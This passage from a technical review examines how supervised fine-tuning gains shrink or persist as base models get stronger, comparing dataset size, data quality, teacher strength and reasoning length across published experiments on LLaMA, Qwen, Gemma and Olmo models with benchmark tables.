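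The Llama 2 mathematics results also disagree with those of Yuan and colleagues, who trained on the same problems and found that better models gained less from each doubling of the data. On the full dataset, the fitted curves give about 21% for Llama 2 7B and about 82% for Llama 2 70B, while Yuan and colleagues measured 41.6% and 63.2%. Differences in the format of the solutions and in how the models generated their answers may explain part of this, but it isn't obvious why they would lower the result for the smaller model and raise it for the larger one.

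The experiment is more convincing as evidence that strong models can still learn from fine-tuning data. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. In both Llama 3 models, formatting mistakes mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more data. If the models had only needed to learn the format, they would have stopped improving much earlier.

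They used data that closely matched each test, however. When they tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples, it solved 14.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 46.5% after 1,000 GSM8K examples. More general data also helped less with precise instructions. By their fits for the smaller models, going from 1,000 to 5,000 examples raised Llama 3 8B's IFEval score by 8.0 points with Conifer, a dataset of requests with detailed constraints, and by 3.4 points with the general-purpose Dolly. (The other fit for the same model and Conifer gives 7.0 points, so a difference of a point or two between models means little.)

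A strong model may already have a skill and still need a lot of data to use it well. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this idea more precise by measuring the length of the shortest program that uses the model to achieve a given score on a task. In SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B, post-training mainly made the program needed to reach a score dramatically shorter, rather than raising the achievable score. By this measure, needing many training examples does not by itself show that the base model lacked the ability.

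### A thousand examples against fifty thousand

In an earlier experiment with general instruction data, the results differed between benchmarks and open-ended requests. In *LIMIT*, Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023) tuned two MosaicML base models on random samples of the company's instruction datasets. On a suite of 34 benchmarks, MPT-7B did as well with 5,000 examples as with all 59,300. MPT-30B, which had its own dataset, did as well with 1,000 examples as with all 56,200.

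More than 50,000 extra examples barely raised either model's benchmark average. If too little data had been limiting the 30B model's scores on these tests, the full dataset should have raised them. The two models had different datasets, so the result doesn't show that the larger one needed fewer examples.

Extra data did help with open-ended requests. Jha and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model's responses with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA. The 7B model's win rate rose from 40.9% with the sample to 45.3% with the full dataset, and the 30B model's from 20.5% to 39.3%. The larger model improved much more, but its sample was also only a fifth the size of the 7B model's, and the researchers trained on each dataset just once. More data may restore more of a strong model's gain on open-ended requests than on benchmarks.

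### When more data lowers the score

Extra examples can also make a model worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five LLaMA models to answer short factual questions from memory. They first measured how often each base model completed each fact correctly, and used this to sort the training data. LLaMA-3 8B often did best with just 240 examples.

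| How often the base model completed the training facts correctly | Score after 240 examples | Score after 1,920 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| 25% to 50% | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| 50% to 75% | 59.1 | 57.7 |
| More than 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 |

The extra examples lowered the score most when they contained facts the model hadn't already learned, and raised it slightly when they contained facts it had learned well. Ye and colleagues report a drop of up to 14%, but that figure appears to compare 240 partly learned facts with 1,920 that the model hadn't learned, so it combines the effects of more data and worse data. The best dataset size also varied among the LLaMA-2 models.

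Memorisation can't explain the damage. The models saw each example once, and after training on 1,920 unknown facts, LLaMA-3 8B could answer only about 17% of the questions it had trained on. Forgetting is a better explanation. Ye and colleagues took the 20% of weights that had changed most, relative to their original size, and restored their base-model values, which raised the score from 45.0 to 54.8. After training on only 240 examples of the same kind, the same repair added less than 4 points, so the larger dataset had done more reversible harm.

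Whether LLaMA-3 70B scores higher than LLaMA-3 8B depends on how the scores are averaged. The researchers divided the test questions into five groups by how well the base model knew the answers, then gave each group equal weight. By that measure, the 70B model scored lower than the 8B model on the topics in the training data after training on 1,920 examples. But the groups contain different questions for each model, because the 70B model knows more. Weighting each group by its number of questions compares both models on the same 9,555 questions, and the 70B model then scores 5 to 8 points higher for every kind of training data.

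Some evidence still suggests that the larger model forgot more. After training on unknown facts, the 8B model correctly answered 83.5% of the questions it had known best on the training topics, while the 70B model answered 72.1%. On other topics, the 70B model did better, at 85.7% compared with 80.3% for the 8B model. Both models used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other.

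In a related result, Zhang and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on more examples often made their translation and summarisation models worse at doing those tasks from examples in the prompt, even as the test loss improved. Adding data could therefore shrink a strong model's gain on a general benchmark while improving its performance on the tasks in the dataset.

### Close to a million examples

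Wang and colleagues saw the gain shrink even with about 490,000 examples, though the much larger Flan-PaLM still gained from a different mixture. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used stronger models and about twice as much data, applying SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Their stage-by-stage comparison for the 405B model starts with the score after SFT, so it doesn't measure how much SFT itself added.

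| Benchmark | 405B after SFT | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Average of nine, without safety | 76.3 | 79.0 | 80.0 |

The later stages added 3.7 points to the average, and nearly two-thirds of that came from AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended requests. Even after about a million instruction examples, this very strong model could still improve a lot at responding to such requests, and most of that improvement came from preference training.

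The main comparison gives average scores of 65.1 for the 8B model and 76.2 for the 70B model. These are scores for the finished models, so they don't show whether the larger models gained less from SFT. Lambert and colleagues released the checkpoints from immediately after SFT, so other researchers can measure the gain at each size by testing those checkpoints and the Llama 3.1 base models on the same questions, giving the base models worked examples.

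Olmo 3 would be a less controlled test, although Ettinger and colleagues also released checkpoints from every stage for the 7B and 32B models. They report that SFT and each later stage improved the versions that reason at length before answering. But they published separate SFT datasets for the two sizes of those versions, so a difference in gain could come from the data. Olmo 3's midtraining also included instruction data, which would make the gain from SFT look smaller at both sizes.

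## Whether better-matched instruction data restores the gain

Better-matched instruction data can make a strong model gain more, though usually not as much as a weak one. In the LLaMA experiments, choosing the best of three datasets for each test roughly doubled the largest model's average gain, but the smallest model still gained almost twice as much. Poorly matched data reduces the gain, and training on responses from a weak model can lower a stronger model's scores.

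The "quality" of a dataset includes whether its responses are correct, how long they are, how many skills it covers, how varied its requests are, and how close its responses are to what the model being trained would have written. Changing one of these properties can restore a strong model's gain relative to a weak model's only if the change helps the strong model more.

### Twelve datasets on one model

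Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 13B separately on each of their twelve datasets. The table shows the change from the base model's score, in points, for nine of those datasets and for the full Tülu mixture.

| Dataset | Source of responses | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TydiQA | Codex-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperNI | Existing language datasets | +7.4 | −10.5 | −34.8 | +7.0 | −15.7 |
| Flan V2 | Existing language datasets | +8.3 | +5.5 | +1.5 | +4.0 | −11.8 |
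| CoT | Human-written reasoning | +1.9 | +25.5 | +2.6 | +4.6 | −4.9 |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | −9.8 | +3.3 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 (untuned) | −11.9 | −3.5 | −8.6 | −1.9 | −16.1 |
| Alpaca | Tuned GPT-3 model | +2.7 | −5.0 | −2.7 | −12.1 | +1.3 |
| Code-Alpaca | Tuned GPT-3 model | +0.2 | −1.0 | −3.7 | −4.3 | +5.6 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Mostly GPT-4 | +4.6 | +2.0 | −0.5 | −19.7 | +8.0 |
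| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | +7.0 | +12.5 | +1.1 | −12.7 | +5.5 |
| Tülu mixture | Seven datasets | +7.0 | +26.0 | +4.0 | +2.4 | +7.3 |

The skills covered by the data matter a great deal. Training on CoT, a dataset of worked reasoning, raised the score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 40.0, while most datasets without such reasoning changed it little or lowered it. No single dataset was best at everything, and the mixture of datasets had the best average score.

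Training on SuperNI cut LLaMA 13B's BBH score from 39.3 to 4.5, but this may not be a loss of reasoning ability. After the same training, LLaMA 7B scored 3.3 when it had to write out its reasoning but 37.4 when it answered directly, above its base model's 32.2. SuperNI's responses average only 39 tokens, so training on them may have made the model less likely to write out its reasoning. However, LLaMA 13B also did badly when it answered directly, scoring 9.4.

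### The same datasets on a stronger model

Comparing two of these datasets shows whether the effect of model size depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues trained several sizes of LLaMA on ShareGPT alone and on a mixture of four human-written datasets: Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant.

| Benchmark | ShareGPT, 7B | ShareGPT, 13B | ShareGPT, 65B | Human-written, 7B | Human-written, 13B | Human-written, 65B |
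|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +13.0 | +7.0 | +2.6 | +14.7 | +7.9 | +1.7 |
| GSM | −0.5 | +12.5 | +9.0 | +15.5 | +24.0 | +10.0 |
| Codex-Eval | +0.7 | +5.5 | +9.3 | −0.3 | −3.6 | −2.3 |
| TydiQA | −15.6 | −12.7 | −25.2 | +4.8 | +3.8 | +1.5 |

(The published table prints +1.7 for the last figure, but the two scores, 56.8 and 58.3, differ by 1.5.)

On MMLU, the gain shrinks as models get larger, whichever dataset they are trained on, so the pattern is not specific to the Tülu mixture. On coding, the smallest model gained most from the full mixture, but the 65B model gained far more than the 7B model from ShareGPT alone. The 65B model could therefore still improve at coding, and the full mixture produced little of that improvement.

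If each model used whichever of the three datasets was best for each of these four tests, the 65B model's average gain would rise from 3.0 points to 5.9, and the 7B model's from 10.5 to 11.0. That would close about a third of the gap between their gains. Choosing the datasets after seeing the scores inflates both gains, but the result suggests that an ill-suited mixture accounts for part of the shrinking gain and that most of it has another cause.

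The choice of data can also determine whether tuning helps or hurts. On TydiQA, LLaMA 65B lost 25.2 points with ShareGPT and gained 1.5 with the human-written data. Wang and colleagues suspect that models get worse at other languages when the training data is mostly English. That can't be the whole reason, because LLaMA 13B still lost nearly ten points with Open Assistant, which includes conversations in many languages. TydiQA also scores word overlap, so a model trained to chat may score lower because it gives the right answer in a long reply.

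Style can also inflate a score. On AlpacaEval, a tuned 13B model's win rate correlated strongly (0.96) with the number of different words it used per response. LLaMA 7B trained on ShareGPT won 62.4% of its comparisons, slightly more than the 65B Tülu model. A dataset with long, varied responses can raise the scores of models of any size on this kind of test without making them more capable.

### Responses from a weaker author

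SFT raises the probability of the example response even when the model could have written a better one. If a model can solve 80% of a set of problems and the author of its training responses could solve only 50%, training will often push the model from a right answer towards a wrong one. A weaker model has fewer right answers to lose, so data from a weak author should reduce a strong model's gain more than a weaker model's, even without overfitting.

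Self-Instruct is a good example, because untuned GPT-3 wrote its responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why training on it lowered most scores. It also hurt the stronger model more. With the same training settings, LLaMA 7B lost an average of 3.0 points across the five benchmarks, while LLaMA 13B lost 8.4. On MMLU, the 7B model gained 4.1 points and the 13B model lost 11.9. The larger model's average lead fell from 6.9 points to 1.5. Self-Instruct's responses also average only 29 tokens, so GPT-3's weakness may not be the only cause.

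Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca allow a closer comparison, since they contain the same requests. Replacing the older model's responses with GPT-4's raised the coding score by 4.5 points at 7B and 6.7 at 13B, and the win rate on open-ended requests by 36 points at 7B and 41 at 13B. GPT-4's responses thus helped the 13B model slightly more, although they were also two and a half times as long as the older model's.

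*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) includes a more direct test. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Tülu3-8B, on responses from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and both got worse at answering questions. The researchers then gave the same two models preference training, in which they learned to favour the 4B model's responses over those of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and both improved. Fine-tuning had taught the larger models to write like the 4B model, while preference training taught them what made its responses better than the 1.7B model's. Tülu3-8B had already been through instruction tuning, so this is evidence about further training more than about a base model's first instruction data.

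Training data written by a weaker model can still help a stronger one. In the school mathematics experiments by Yuan and colleagues, LLaMA 33B gained nothing from training on its own correct solutions but improved when trained on those of smaller models. Filtering can remove a weaker model's mistakes while keeping useful variety.

Another way to avoid the problem is to have the strong model write the responses and use the weak one only for feedback. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on the strong model's answers without supplying solutions or grades. Training then teaches the strong model to respond without the comments as it would after reading them.

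### Twenty authors for the same requests

A weaker model can write better training responses for a given student than a stronger one. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models respond to the same 100,000 requests, then trained five base models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, separately on each set of responses for two epochs. They also trained a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B, on responses from some of the 20 models. The table gives the average of each student's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests.

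| Author of the responses | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.9 | 8.2 | 16.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9 | 10.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 11.5 | 9.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.6 | 5.4 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.5 | 5.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.7 | 10.4 | 30.3 |

All three base models did slightly worse when trained on responses from Llama 3.1 405B than on responses from the 70B version. Gemma 2 2B did best when trained on responses from its own instruction-tuned version. Xu and colleagues attribute this to compatibility, meaning that a base model learns more easily from responses to which it already assigns high probability.

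However, compatibility is not enough if the model writing the responses writes poor ones. Qwen2.5 3B also did best with responses from its own tuned version, but for Qwen2 1.5B, responses from its tuned version were among the worst. These results don't quite test a model learning from its own responses, because the models that wrote the responses had all gone through their developers' full post-training.

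To predict the best author without training, Xu and colleagues combined the two properties in a single score:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + 3L}$$

Here *r* is the average rating that a reward model gives to an author's responses, and *L* is the base model's average loss on them before training. The score's correlation with the authors' ranking averaged 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The rating alone reached 0.87, so compatibility added little to a good measure of response quality.

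Which model wrote the responses also mattered more than which of its responses were used. A 4-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the best-rated of five responses from Gemma 2 9B had an average win rate of 13.9, compared with 12.0 when trained on the worst-rated. Ordinary sampling gave 13.8, so selecting the best-rated responses barely helped.

The quality of the model writing the training responses mattered most for the strongest student. Using responses from Qwen2.5 72B instead of Qwen2.5 3B raised Llama 3.2 3B's score by about 4 points and Llama 3.1 8B's by nearly 17. Weak responses can therefore hold back a stronger model more, at least on open-ended requests. Xu and colleagues did not publish scores from before the training, so their results show which data was better for each model but not how much each model gained.

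### Reasoning that only larger models can use

In mathematics, which of two kinds of training data works better can depend on the model's size. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on solutions to competition problems from a set of 7,500. Each comparison used only problems for which both solutions reached the correct answer, so the correctness of the final answers can't explain the differences in results.

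The first comparison was between long solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, which reconsiders and backtracks as it reasons, and short ones from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The second was between solutions from Qwen2.5 72B and Qwen2.5 3B. The table shows the difference in the trained models' average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Model being trained | Long minus short solutions | 72B author minus 3B author |
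|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.7 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | +1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

Training on long solutions hurt every model up to 3 billion parameters and helped every larger one. Two of the five tests have only about 30 or 40 problems, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the effect reversed with size in both model families, which is hard to dismiss as noise. Li and colleagues found that a small model trained on long solutions could get stuck repeating itself and fail to stop. Qwen2.5 3B scored 45.9 when trained on one part long solutions to four parts short ones, compared with 40.3 on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone.

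The small models' difficulty may come more from a lack of knowledge than from their size. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller disadvantage with long solutions than the general model of the same size.

In this experiment, Qwen2.5 3B was also trained on its own solutions, filtered to keep the correct ones. It scored 39.4, about the same as when it was trained on the 72B model's solutions (39.7) but 4 points lower than when it was trained on the 32B model's short solutions. Together with the LLaMA 33B result, this suggests that a model's own correct answers are a safe source of training data but not necessarily the best one.

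Li and colleagues started from models that were already instruction-tuned, though they report that the difference between small and large models was usually greater when they started from base models. They also used LoRA and a higher learning rate for the 32B and 70B models, which might exaggerate the results at those sizes. But the sign changes between 3B and 8B, where they used the same method.

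### What predicted improvement in a thousand fine-tuning runs

If the match between instruction data and the base model matters, a model should improve more when trained on responses to which it already assigns higher probability. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than a thousand models trained from 12 base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its main comparison used 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and tested ten of the base models on 12 benchmarks.

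The best predictor of improvement was perplexity, a measure of how poorly the base model predicted a dataset's text before training. Lower perplexity went with greater improvement for many models and tasks. Example length was a weaker predictor. Topic similarity between the dataset and the test had no significant effect overall (a correlation of 0.11), although mathematics data improved mathematics scores and code data improved coding.

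With only ten datasets, perplexity may partly reflect other differences between them. The Flan datasets, for instance, hurt most scores, but they also consist of old language tasks, often with one-word answers. The link between low perplexity and larger gains also doesn't carry over to comparisons between weak and strong models. A stronger base model has lower perplexity on most text, so if low perplexity always meant a larger gain, strong models should gain more from the same data, not less.

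Some effects were common to nearly all the base models. Alpaca and UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, usually helped, while the hand-picked LIMA examples did not help much more than either. Scores on tests of similar skills also tended to rise and fall together in every model. The relationships between datasets varied much more from model to model, and two datasets with similar effects on one model could have conflicting effects on another. Some models improved with almost every dataset and others with hardly any. Harada and colleagues tested no larger models, so they can't say whether strength explains these differences.

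### A selected fifth of the data

Removing poor or redundant examples might help strong models most, if they have already mastered the easy ones. Song, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *IterSelectTune*, had LLaMA-2 7B respond to a sample of instructions and asked GPT-4 whether each response was better than the one in the dataset. If it wasn't, they counted the instruction as hard. They trained a small classifier to predict GPT-4's judgement and used it to pick hard and varied examples from a pool of 120,000.

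Fine-tuning LLaMA-2 7B on the selected 20% of the pool raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 34.9 to 46.2. The average was 44.1 with the full pool and 41.6 with a random 20%. Selecting for variety alone raised it to only 42.5, so most of the advantage came from favouring hard examples. Song and colleagues then compared selected and full data on two stronger base models.

| Base model | Advantage on eight benchmarks | Advantage without RTE | Advantage on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
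|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | +2.1 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.9 | +1.8 | +1.8 |

They conclude that the advantage of selection narrows for stronger models, but this conclusion depends on one benchmark, RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Selection raised the RTE score by 7.6 points for LLaMA-2 7B and lowered it by 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Without RTE, Llama 3.1 8B benefited most, as it did on AlpacaEval. Selection improved results overall, but there is no consistent sign that it helps weak or strong models more.

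### Which parts of quality change the gap

The skill of the response writer and the difficulty of the reasoning are the aspects of data quality most likely to change the gap between weak and strong models. Responses from a weak writer limit a strong model more than a weak one, and long reasoning helps large models but hurts small ones. Developers who train both models on the same simple responses may therefore underestimate how much the stronger one can learn.

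What the instruction data covers mostly determines which scores improve. Coverage can restore a strong model's gain where the model still has something to learn, as ShareGPT did for coding in LLaMA 65B. It did not restore the gain on MMLU, where the largest model gained only a little from each of the three datasets. Improving the data's style and selection seems to raise scores for both weak and strong models.

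Correct answers may matter less than expected. Olmo3-7B learned more from long solutions with wrong final answers than from correct ones. But no experiment here varied correctness across base models of different strengths, so its effect on the gap is unknown.
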